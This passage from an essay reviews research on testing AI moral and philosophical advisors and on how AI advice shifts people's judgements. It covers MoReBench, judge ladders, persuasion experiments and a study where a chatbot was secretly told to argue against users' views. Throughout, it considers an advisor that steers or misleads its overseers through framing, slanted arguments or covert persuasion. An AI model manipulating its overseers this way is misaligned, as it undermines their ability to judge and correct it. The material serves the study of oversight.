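*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, professional philosophers listed what a good analysis should include and how much each point was worth. An AI judge then checked a model's answer against the list. Even leading models earned only about 60% to 75% of the marks.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low marks are due more to the test than to the models' reasoning. Lazar had also worked on the more pessimistic *Discerning What Matters*. A good essay on a dilemma follows one line of thought and doesn't mention every consideration, so a model may have noticed something it left out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write a list of criteria, as the philosophers had, and measured how much of the philosophers' list each model covered in 100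 cases.

| Model | Score for an ordinary answer | Score for a list of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' lists also contained points that the philosophers had left out. In 100 cases chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most distinctive material, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists, 2.26 times the 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. These totals pool the lists of eleven models. The models mentioned deception or manipulation far more often (185 points to 23), while the philosophers more often mentioned general duties and effects on institutions.

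Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of MoReBench's criteria were too specific. The philosophers who wrote them were instructed to include only what most good answers would contain. After Zhu and Lazar had AI models rewrite the overly specific criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

This is good evidence that the original marks were too harsh, but weaker evidence that the models reason well, because the changes that raised the marks also removed most of the differences between models. In ordinary answers, the four small models in the table trail the large ones by about ten points or more, but LLaMA 3.1 8B writes a more complete list than Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%. Small models may really know most of the relevant considerations, as Zhu and Lazar suggest. If so, knowing them is only a small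 part of philosophical skill, and the test can't measure the rest. GPT-5.4 also did much of the rewriting and was one of the models that benefited.

The test measures agreement with philosophers about which points are relevant. Zhu and Lazar say that criteria of this kind don't test whether an argument is coherent or free of fallacies. An advisor could mention every serious view about digital minds, score close to 100%, and still give the wrong view the most weight. Nobody gave human philosophers the original essay task, so nobody knows whether 60% is a poor mark.

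Some errors are easier to catch because testers don't need to know the right answer. If a model condemns an action and then approves of it when a tester changes only the wording, at least one verdict is wrong. Kilov and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers flipped models' verdicts this way, although the same models had "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Overseers should run such tests themselves, because an advisor vulnerable to framing is likely to pass the effect on to the people it advises. The tests would still miss an advisor that gives the same wrong verdict however the question is worded.

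### When philosophers do the marking

Expert judges might catch mistakes that the public misses. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) had the same group of philosophers rate philosophical answers each year without knowing whether an AI or a second group of human experts wrote them. The AI eventually scored higher than the experts on clarity (4.6 to 4.2) and originality (3.8 to 3.6). In interviews, the philosophers insisted that only humans could think originally, and they became more critical of the AI's capacity for real thought while its scores were rising.

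Matthew Adelstein is less impressed, and in the guest post for Forethought he places current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students and professional philosophers. Both assessments could be right, since an AI may be better at writing a clear answer to a set question than at finding a new argument that survives years of criticism.

A wrong answer can also be clear and original, so the overseers couldn't use high marks for those qualities to decide which essay on digital minds to believe. Readers may also give an essay credit for its fluency alone. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use "linguistic pareidolia" to mean people's tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike language, much as they see faces in clouds. According to the review *From Text to Discovery* (2026), specialists could tell philosophical text by GPT-3,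 a 2020 model, from the work of philosophers such as Daniel Dennett more often than chance, but less reliably than researchers had expected.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reverses the roles by having models judge philosophical arguments and comparing their judgments with existing ratings. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. In one of its worst mistakes, Claude Opus 4 misjudged a critique after little reasoning, which the paper describes as a fairly typical failure. Showing a model worked examples made it reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures. The paper also raises the possibility that safety training makes models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which would fit Dai's suspicion that alignment training could damage philosophical ability. Because the test measures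 agreement with raters about the quality of arguments, it could expose an advisor that is fooled by bad arguments, but not one that recognizes them and uses them on the overseers.

### Attempts to define the target

It would be easier to design a test if people agreed on what philosophical competence is. Thane Ruthenis proposed definitions of philosophy and wisdom in an entry that won $6,000 in a competition, reported in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Ruthenis defines philosophy as finding new ways to divide reality into parts that people can study separately. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about some system, and let H be a summary of it in terms of higher-level concepts. H is a good summary if, for each fact Lᵢ,

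P(Lᵢ | H and all the other facts) = P(Lᵢ | H)

Anyone who knows H learns nothing more about one detail from the others. For example, if a doctor knows that a child has measles, seeing the rash barely helps them predict the fever. A philosopher thinking about digital minds might look for a concept that does the same for the minds' reports, internal states and behaviour. "Suffering" might be that concept, or people might need a new one.

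A great advantage of the definition is that people could partly check it by measurement, but the competition's judges doubted that it defines philosophy. Bradford Saad thought it captured at best a narrow aspect of the subject. David Manley pointed out that theoretical physicists also look for the best concepts to describe their field, and that philosophy tends to take over where evidence can't settle which concepts are best. Manley also questioned the mathematics, because one high-level state can correspond to many incompatible sets of details, just as a tree is still a tree with one leaf more or less.

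Ruthenis would treat moral philosophy the same way, as a summary of people's moral reactions, but grants that somebody has to decide which reactions to include and that this decision involves an "ought". A concept could organise every fact about the digital minds without settling how much those minds matter morally.

Ruthenis defines wisdom as the ability to predict how well a rule of thumb will work. For example, an overseer might rely on the rule that whatever complains is suffering. A wise overseer would predict that this rule would work badly on programs that learned to complain by copying people.

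Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) have a similar idea in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They see wisdom as a way of handling problems that analysis can't solve, for example because the values involved have no common scale. People have many strategies for such problems, and these often conflict. The overseers would close the data centre if they followed "don't risk causing suffering", but open it if they followed "don't give up cures because of a speculation". Wisdom also requires metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, examples of which are intellectual humility and the ability to balance several viewpoints. Metacognition lets people seek missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and notice when a strategy has produced an absurd result.

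To test an AI's reasoning, Johnson and colleagues would start from tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Testers would write new, detailed versions of these tasks, and experts would score the AI's reflections against criteria fixed in advance. Other models could do the scoring if their marks agreed with one another. Such tests would measure the quality of reasoning and could expose an overconfident advisor. But an AI might learn to sound humble and balanced because judges reward that tone, and the overseers might then trust its mistakes more. Johnson and colleagues warn that an answer may please a judge for the wrong reasons. They conclude that testing in advance has limits, and that people should introduce such systems into the real world slowly and see how they do. That would work for many kinds of advice, but if Dai is right that ground truth is missing, it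 would not work for advice about the moral weight of software.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes looking for structural conditions that competent moral reasoning would have to meet whatever values it served, without comparing AI with people. This would suit overseers who don't want to choose a moral tradition before they start. But a consistent, well-organised set of wrong values could presumably meet such conditions too.

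In a more modest entry in the AI Impacts competition, Gabriel Recchia suggests building collections of examples for particular skills, such as detecting errors and identifying misleading statements. Testers could insert a mistake into a sound argument and see whether the advisor finds it. Because they would know the right answer, they could measure whether the advisor's answers are true, within a narrow range. The test would also show whether the advisor could warn overseers about someone else's misleading argument, but not whether it uses misleading arguments itself. Success with planted mistakes may also not carry over to natural ones, since a detection method that Wen and colleagues tried failed to carry over in this way.

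### A ladder of judges

Human judges will eventually face an advisor whose work they can't assess. Adelstein's plan for this relies on the claim that people can recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own. It goes as follows:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on their skill in philosophy, without rewarding them for agreeing with the graders.
2. Developers change the AIs to improve their grades, until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
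3. These AIs grade the next generation, which developers improve in the same way.
4. Each new generation grades its successors, for as long as judges can recognise work better than their own.

Adelstein would have graders stay as neutral as possible between theories, but would allow them to count an absurd conclusion as a sign of bad reasoning. If an AI concluded that the Earth was flat, for example, it must have made a mistake in its reasoning.

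The plan needs each generation to be good at judging moral arguments, not only at writing them. Galatolo and colleagues found that the two abilities usually go together in current models, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But Phi 3 14B came third at judging and only eighth at writing, while Qwen 2.5 7B came twelfth at judging and seventh at writing. Choosing each generation for its writing might therefore select some poor judges, and humans would find this harder to notice with each generation.

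A shared bias could do more damage than an occasional poor judge. Suppose human philosophers slightly overrate arguments from simple general principles. The candidates for each new generation vary in skill and, independently, in how much they favour such arguments. Judges score each candidate by adding half of its leaning towards general principles to its skill, and choose the highest scorer of ten. On average, the winner is 1.38 standard deviations more skilled than its predecessor and leans 0.69 further towards general principles. If every winner judges the next ten candidates with the same slight bias, after ten generations skill has risen by 13.8 standard deviations and the leaning by 6.9. The judges see a clear improvement at each step, but the overseers end up with a highly skilled advisor that gives hardly any weight to particular cases, such as that of a program begging its operator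 not to delete it.

These figures are invented, and a real bias might shrink as the judges became more skilled. Adelstein hopes for something like this. He argues that enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy may likewise reveal which moral theories are true. Biologists, however, had fossils to correct them. Adelstein also thinks people already have substantial knowledge that mere consistency can't explain, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't begin five minutes ago looking just as old. But he grants elsewhere in the post that careful reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, so that a reasoner with the wrong starting points would stay wrong.

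An AI that can't feel pleasure or pain might fail to understand why pain is bad. Every generation on the ladder could share this error, which bears directly on the data centre. Adelstein replies that AIs pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that if consciousness proves necessary, people should create conscious AIs to do the reflecting. The overseers could hardly follow the second suggestion, because they convened partly to find out which AIs are conscious.

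### Shulman's plan

Adelstein considers a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman arguably the most promising. It takes its standard from questions that people can check:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. These differ in how far they trust intuitions, whether they prefer intuitions about cases or about general principles, how they trade simplicity against fit with the data, and how they extend lessons from observable matters to unobservable ones.
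2. Testers compare the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting.
3. People put philosophical questions to the AIs with the best records and trust their answers, perhaps combining the views of several winners so that no single AI's quirks decide the result.

Unlike the ladder, this plan measures truth, so it would catch a persuasive AI that kept making wrong predictions. It fails if the best way to reason about checkable questions is not the best way to reason about philosophy. Adelstein's example is that success in science may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

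The test can also distinguish between constitutions only if they give different answers to checkable questions. Suppose two AIs differ only in how much they trust a strong moral reaction to a particular case. This difference may never affect a proof or a forecast, in which case both AIs would get the same score even if one would tell the overseers to close the data centre and the other to open it. The test would then give no basis for choosing between them on the question the overseers care about.

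The plan would remove some errors that affect checkable answers. Adelstein mentions that people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and he expects a superintelligence to be free of such ordinary biases. That would be an advantage in thinking about a billion minds. He also argues that if AIs with excellent records in other fields can't do philosophy, it is hard to see how people could ever be sure that any AI had the right answers. He may well be right, but that doesn't make the plan's answers more reliable.

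Dai had doubted this general approach in an earlier exchange with Shulman. Shulman expected aligned AI to apply to every subject, including philosophy, the methods that correct errors in science and prediction markets, such as cross-examination, consistency checks and forecasting. He thought people's beliefs would strongly converge if these methods could be made to work. Dai replied that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to use different methods, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques suited both equally well. Dai was also sceptical of new and untested ideas in general, and had not yet seen a detailed account of Shulman's.

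Another participant asked whether people who are good at science and people who are good at philosophy are so different, and suggested that both need intelligence and careful thinking. Dai answered that cryptographers need plenty of both to survive in their field, yet most of them are not particularly good philosophers. He guessed that philosophy also requires good philosophical intuitions, but had little idea how to analyse these further. The example is anecdotal, and many cryptographers may never have tried to do philosophy. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, models that are stronger in general also tend to judge philosophical arguments better, which gives Shulman some support, although "better" here means only closer to the raters' opinions.

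### When models agree

Adelstein would check both plans by having developers train several independent lines of AI philosophers and trust them where they agree, since reasoners that are finding the truth should converge on it. He would also compare the results of the ladder with those of Shulman's plan.

Agreement among AIs is weaker evidence if they could all have made the same mistake. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each of five AIs has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the chance that they are right is 98.6%. If all five learned the answer from the same texts, the chance is 70%, the same as for one AI. If there is a 50% chance that they share a source, unanimous agreement raises the chance that they are right from 70% to only about 74%.

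Current models seem to share a narrow outlook. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared models' and people's judgements of real moral dilemmas. The models matched people well where most people agreed, but where people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinions and relied too heavily on a smaller set of values. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the difference. If several models draw on the same few values, they may agree about digital minds because they all overlooked the same considerations.

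Both plans would also make the AIs more likely to agree, because every line on the ladder could begin with the same human graders, and every winner in Shulman's plan would have passed the same examinations. The overseers could estimate how serious the problem is by measuring how often the AIs give the same wrong answers to checkable questions. The more often they do, the less extra trust their agreement about digital minds deserves. Even if they rarely do, they could still share an error that only appears in philosophy.

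## Experiments on how advice changes moral judgement

An AI advisor that passed all of these tests could still mislead the overseers if their moral judgements shift for bad reasons. Psychologists have measured how easily moral judgements shift, first without AI and more recently with AI systems giving the advice.

### Order and framing effects in philosophers

The imaginary overseers who read pages A, B and C followed simple rules that made their conclusion depend on the reading order. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman looked for order effects in professional philosophers, the people who should resist them best. They showed the philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups.

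The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, according to which harming someone as a means of helping others is worse than harming them as a side effect. After one order 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% after the other.

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to make the effect disappear. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one, somebody flips a switch that sends the boxcar down a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody either pushes a hiker into its path or drops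 a person there through a trapdoor.

On average, people rated the switch case 3.2 if they read it first and 4.2 if they read it second. The share who gave it the same rating as pushing the hiker was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first. These figures combine philosophers and non-philosophers, and the philosophers were not detectably less affected by the order.

The framing effects were larger still. Participants read about a disaster that would otherwise kill 600 or 800 people, and chose between rescuing a fixed number and gambling on rescuing everyone. Both options would save the same number on average. Among the philosophers, 79% gambled when the options stated how many people would die, compared with 32% when they stated how many would be saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%.

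Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order and framing effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew these puzzles, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion.

Choosing philosophers as overseers would therefore give little protection against an advisor that controls the order and wording of the cases. But even the participants who had to reflect typically spent less than two minutes on a case, while the overseers could spend years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results, and still doubted that a philosopher who had written extensively about such cases would reverse a verdict because of the order in which the cases appeared.

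The effect on principles also looks less reliable than the effect on verdicts. In the second study, the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect at nearly the same rate in either order (59% and 62%), which is mildly good news for overseers who have to write rules. But support for another principle did shift, as 32% of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor said that doing harm face to face is morally better than doing it at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push.

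Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a broader test in which moral philosophers and laypeople judged five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. One asked whether a man should divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in the swimmers "being saved", and others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". Across the five scenarios together, framing influenced both groups. The average effect was smaller for the philosophers, but that difference could have been due to chance. In the shark case, the wording clearly affected only the laypeople, but Wiegmann acknowledged that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

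Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can predict without experiments which framings will mislead philosophers. The overseers would have to test which wordings affect people like them, and they could test only the wordings that somebody had thought of.

### Whether seeing both versions helps

A framing effect isn't always a mistake. One reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's post suggested that "killed" implies an intention to kill, and that people who respond to this implication are using a rule of thumb that usually works. Schwitzgebel and Cushman considered a similar defence of the gambling results. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", the safe option is better under that wording. If this explained the results, the wording should matter just as much in the second scenario a person reads, but people who had just read a similar scenario with the opposite wording gave answers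 closer to an even split.

This suggests that showing people both versions is a partial remedy. *No luck for moral luck* (2019) found something similar using pairs of people who behave equally badly and differ only in luck. For example, two drunk drivers set off for home, and one of them kills a child who stumbles into the road. The outcome affected verdicts when different participants judged each case, but when the same participants judged both, the vast majority blamed the lucky and the unlucky person equally.

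The remedy works less well for the boxcar cases, where the order still mattered even though everyone saw both versions. This is probably because most people agree that luck shouldn't affect blame once they notice that it does, but they disagree about whether pushing someone is worse than flipping a switch. The overseers may face a similar disagreement. If the advisor shows them "a billion individuals" beside "one program, run a billion times", they will see that the descriptions differ, but deciding whether the difference matters is part of their task.

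### AI advice on moral dilemmas

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that advice from ChatGPT shifted people's answers to trolley problems, even when people knew that a chatbot had written it and it gave no justification. *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff's 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports that people in these experiments also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them. ChatGPT at the time could give opposite advice on the same dilemma if the wording changed.

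Wolff tested whether the result holds for other dilemmas and whether people treat AI and human advice differently. In the first of four studies, 1,168 people, mostly students in Germany, saw up to nine dilemmas. Three had no moral content, three involved moral questions at some distance, and three were hard cases such as whom to sacrifice in a lifeboat. Wolff later dropped one of the non-moral cases because nearly everyone gave the same answer to it.

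Before answering, participants read a few sentences recommending one of the two options and giving a reason. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a human moral expert. A control group received no advice. For each dilemma, the advice was randomly either deontological, appealing to a moral rule, or utilitarian, appealing to the best overall result.

Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when it was labelled as coming from an AI and by 78% when it was labelled as coming from a human. In a typical dilemma, this would raise the share of people making that choice from about 42% to 56%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect under either label. Overall, people's choices matched the advice about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so most decisions would have been the same without it.

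In the second study, 754 people faced everyday conflicts between helping someone else and looking after themselves. Wolff drew on twenty such conflicts, half involving people close to the participant and half involving strangers. This time advice shifted choices in both directions. Without advice, a typical participant chose the selfish option about 37% of the time. Selfish advice from an AI raised this to about 50%, and altruistic advice from an AI lowered it to about 31%. Human advice had broadly similar effects.

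In the third study, participants received advice from both an AI and a human. They mostly followed the advice when the sources agreed. When the sources disagreed, participants chose based on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, with no general preference for the AI or the human. In the fourth study, people made a decision, received advice and decided again. They were considerably less likely to keep their original choice if the advice opposed it. An overseer who writes down a view before consulting the advisor may therefore still give it up, though the written record would show the change.

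Wolff also gave participants in the first study a questionnaire that measures wisdom through traits such as self-reflection and acceptance of other viewpoints. People who scored higher were very slightly more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was good, so the result does not support the hope that wise overseers would be harder to influence.

Distrusting AI advisors doesn't seem to protect people much either. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expected AI advisors to be more utilitarian and trusted them less for it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. In some settings, the AI label may even make people more receptive. Stanford Graduate School of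 Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political argument if they thought an AI had written it.

### Deferring to advice and weighing its reasons

A shift in opinion doesn't by itself show whether an advisor has steered someone or taught them something. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. People defer when they believe something because of who or what said it. If they weigh the reasons themselves, even a bad source can give them a good argument.

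Landes and colleagues looked for signs of deference in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza. If people defer, advice should persuade them more when they think well of its source. In the first study, participants read identical advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human philosopher. They rated the human as more trustworthy but followed both equally. In the second, participants talked to a real AI that had earlier given them either sensible or irrelevant advice. Its later advice was equally persuasive in both cases, so by this test neither study found deference.

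The other sign of deference comes from the third study, in which the AI backed its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer on its own and defer to it if it seems good enough, without considering how reliable the AI has been.

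Another possible explanation is that, in a dilemma about pizza, a bare recommendation to share reminds people of reasons they already know, which they then weigh properly. This is less likely for a question about digital minds, where most people have few reasons ready. Landes and colleagues' result therefore doesn't settle whether overseers would defer, but it suggests that when a well-argued answer persuades them, something other than its arguments may be responsible.

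In Wolff's experiments, the option that the advice favoured was chosen at random, so chance also determined how some people answered. Those people could have explained their answers with the reasons in the advice, but none of them would have mentioned the random draw. If an advisor could persuade the same dozen overseers to give digital minds either full moral weight or none, depending on which side it had to argue, their agreement would be poor evidence that they had learned the answer.

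The overseers could run this test themselves by having the advisor argue for opposite conclusions to different groups. But large shifts in both directions would not prove that the advisor had steered people, because each group may have heard good arguments that were new to it. In that case, the problem would be that each group heard only one side.

It is also hard to say what an uninfluenced judgement would be. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that people construct their moral values as a situation requires, so they are never free enough of bias to state their "true" ones. Even a control group's answers may depend on how the questions are worded. An experiment can therefore measure how much difference advice makes, but not how far it moves people from an undistorted view.

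Liu and colleagues distinguish advisors that recommend actions from Socratic assistants, which use dialogue to help people reason. Neither Wolff nor Landes and colleagues compared the two types. A Socratic assistant's questions might encourage people to weigh reasons for themselves, but an assistant that chooses every question also controls which reasons come up.

### AI against expert human persuaders

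Moral advice in these experiments usually ran to a few sentences. Longer conversations have larger effects, at least on political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively, using 6,923 listeners. In the three experiments on opinion, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

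The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. One group had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament, and the competitive debaters included four world champions. The table compares the average change with the average change among people who had an unrelated chat.

| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' ratings, in points | Further change when an AI persuaded, in points |
|---|---|---|
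| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI, though the improvement in their own performance could have been due to chance. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

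AI seems to have persuaded better because it made more factual claims. An unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation, compared with about 12 for a constrained one. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well, and listeners were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim may persuade people a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The second explanation would count as steering, since few people would give the length of a list as their reason for changing their minds.

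The overseers could adopt the same constraint, limiting their advisor to short messages at a human pace. This would probably reduce its influence, but it would also make the advisor less helpful. Listeners rated the constrained AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale.

In a fourth experiment, either an AI or a professional canvasser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though £1 is a small sacrifice.

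Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When people in the charity experiment had another £1 to give, neither effect was detectable.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

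The listeners in those experiments had signed up to discuss a given topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot for everyday tasks and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it. After giving everyone four weeks to get used to the chatbot, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It could do so only in passing, when the subject came up naturally.

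After eight weeks, these users' views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction of the argument. In a vote on the policy, this would be about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. That conversation shifted their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

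Users had few chances to see the hidden arguments. Only 60% of those targeted had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. The average was two or three such conversations in eight weeks. But low exposure explains only part of the difference, and a passing remark in a chat about something else also seems to persuade very little. If the arguments had no effect on the other 40%, their effect on those who saw them was about 0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

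Velez and colleagues take this as a reason to worry less about chatbots secretly changing people's politics. It is much less reassuring for the overseers, because they talk to their advisor about digital minds all the time, which gives it constant opportunities to influence their views. An earlier test on the same site is closer to their situation. The researchers paid users to discuss an assigned topic, social media, with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably in some cases and to give a balanced view in others. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

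The open conversations about basic income also show why a shift can be hard to interpret. They moved supporters of the policy 0.42 standard deviations towards the other side, and opponents 0.22. If one side was right, the AI moved some people away from the truth. But it may be reasonable for people who mainly know their own side's arguments to become less sure after hearing the other side's.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests that this loss of confidence is the main effect. In the study, an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing views on subjects such as housing and immigration. It lowered their confidence for up to 21 days but did not raise it. If moral views change in the same way, an advisor could more easily weaken the overseers' beliefs than strengthen them. That would help the overseers correct mistakes, but it could also make them lose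 a sound conviction, and Gloor's more conservative reflectors would be right to guard theirs.

### When an AI writes the group's position

The people in these experiments decided alone, but the overseers have to agree on rules. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups drawn from more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each group's members wrote their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement that all of them might accept. The members criticised the draft, and the AI wrote another. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

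Less division is good if the group has found a position that its members share, but several positions may be equally acceptable to them. Suppose the overseers' views on how much a digital mind should count range from 0.3 to 0.5 of a person, and each would sign anything within 0.2 of their own view. All twelve would then sign any figure from 0.3 to 0.5. With a billion minds in the data centre, the two ends of that range differ by the moral weight of 200 million people, and the mediator chooses where in the range the draft falls. Everyone could approve of the result and rate the process as fair, whichever figure it chose.

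To detect such a bias, researchers would have to give the same opinions to several mediators and compare the statements that groups accept, because high approval ratings wouldn't reveal the bias.

### How sheltered overseers would differ

People in these experiments mostly answered quickly, and little depended on their answers. The overseers would care far more about getting the answer right. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between examining the arguments and relying on cues such as the speaker's authority, and motivated people should do more of the former. That should protect the overseers from bare recommendations and long lists of claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that changes of opinion tend to last longer when they follow careful thought. An advisor that presents a slanted selection of good arguments might therefore change the overseers' minds less often but for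 longer.

Overseers would also know that their advisor might influence them, but this general awareness seems to do little. People follow moral advice that they know comes from an AI, and philosophers who knew about framing effects were as susceptible as those who didn't. A specific warning, such as that this advisor tends to favour arguments from general principles, might work better, but somebody would first have to discover the tendency. Overseers could also overreact to a warning and reject good advice.

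Expertise probably makes the overseers slightly harder for an AI advisor to persuade, at most. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI outdid human persuaders by 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less, which suggests that knowledge helps a little. But any expertise the overseers gained from AI systems would be less independent of the advisor than a voter's knowledge of housing policy is of a chatbot.

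The advisor would also have a different aim from the AI in the persuasion experiments, which researchers told to change people's minds. An advisor meant to help would push less hard, so each conversation should have a smaller effect. Because its training selected for answers that people liked, it could still lean consistently one way, like the chatbot that presented social media favourably.

The difference that matters most is probably time. The overseers might consult their advisor for years, whereas the longest of these experiments lasted about three months. Fading offers less protection when conversations are frequent. In the social media test, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, or roughly 84% per week if it faded steadily. If the overseers had one such conversation a week, and each added the same push to whatever was left of the earlier ones, the total would level off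 at

0.168 / (1 − 0.84) ≈ 1.1 standard deviations,

more than six times the effect of a single conversation. Real effects may not add up like this, since people tire of familiar arguments and run out of room to move. Velez and colleagues saw no sign of a growing effect in their weekly surveys, but most of their users met the hidden argument only a few times, if at all.

Part of the fading may also have come from ordinary life, since Hackenburg and colleagues' participants went back to friends, newspapers and colleagues who disagreed with them for up to ten months. The advisor's effects might therefore fade more slowly inside the shelter. The overseers could counter this by regularly hearing from people who had never used the advisor, although they would bring back some of the outside pressure the shelter was meant to exclude.

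## Observations of people discussing values with deployed assistants

In all these experiments, researchers chose the topic and usually the side the AI took. In ordinary use, people bring their own questions and nobody tells the AI what to advise. Anthropic has studied several large samples of such conversations with Claude. To protect users' privacy, other copies of Claude read the conversations, and the researchers see only aggregated results.

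### Supporting, reframing and resisting

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A model removed those that mainly called for facts, leaving 308,210. Claude then read each of these with several separate prompts. With one, it identified the values that the assistant's answers expressed or implied. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, Claude might record "personal agency". With another, it identified values that the user had stated outright, and with a third, it sorted the assistant's response to the user's values into one of seven categories.

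| Response to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
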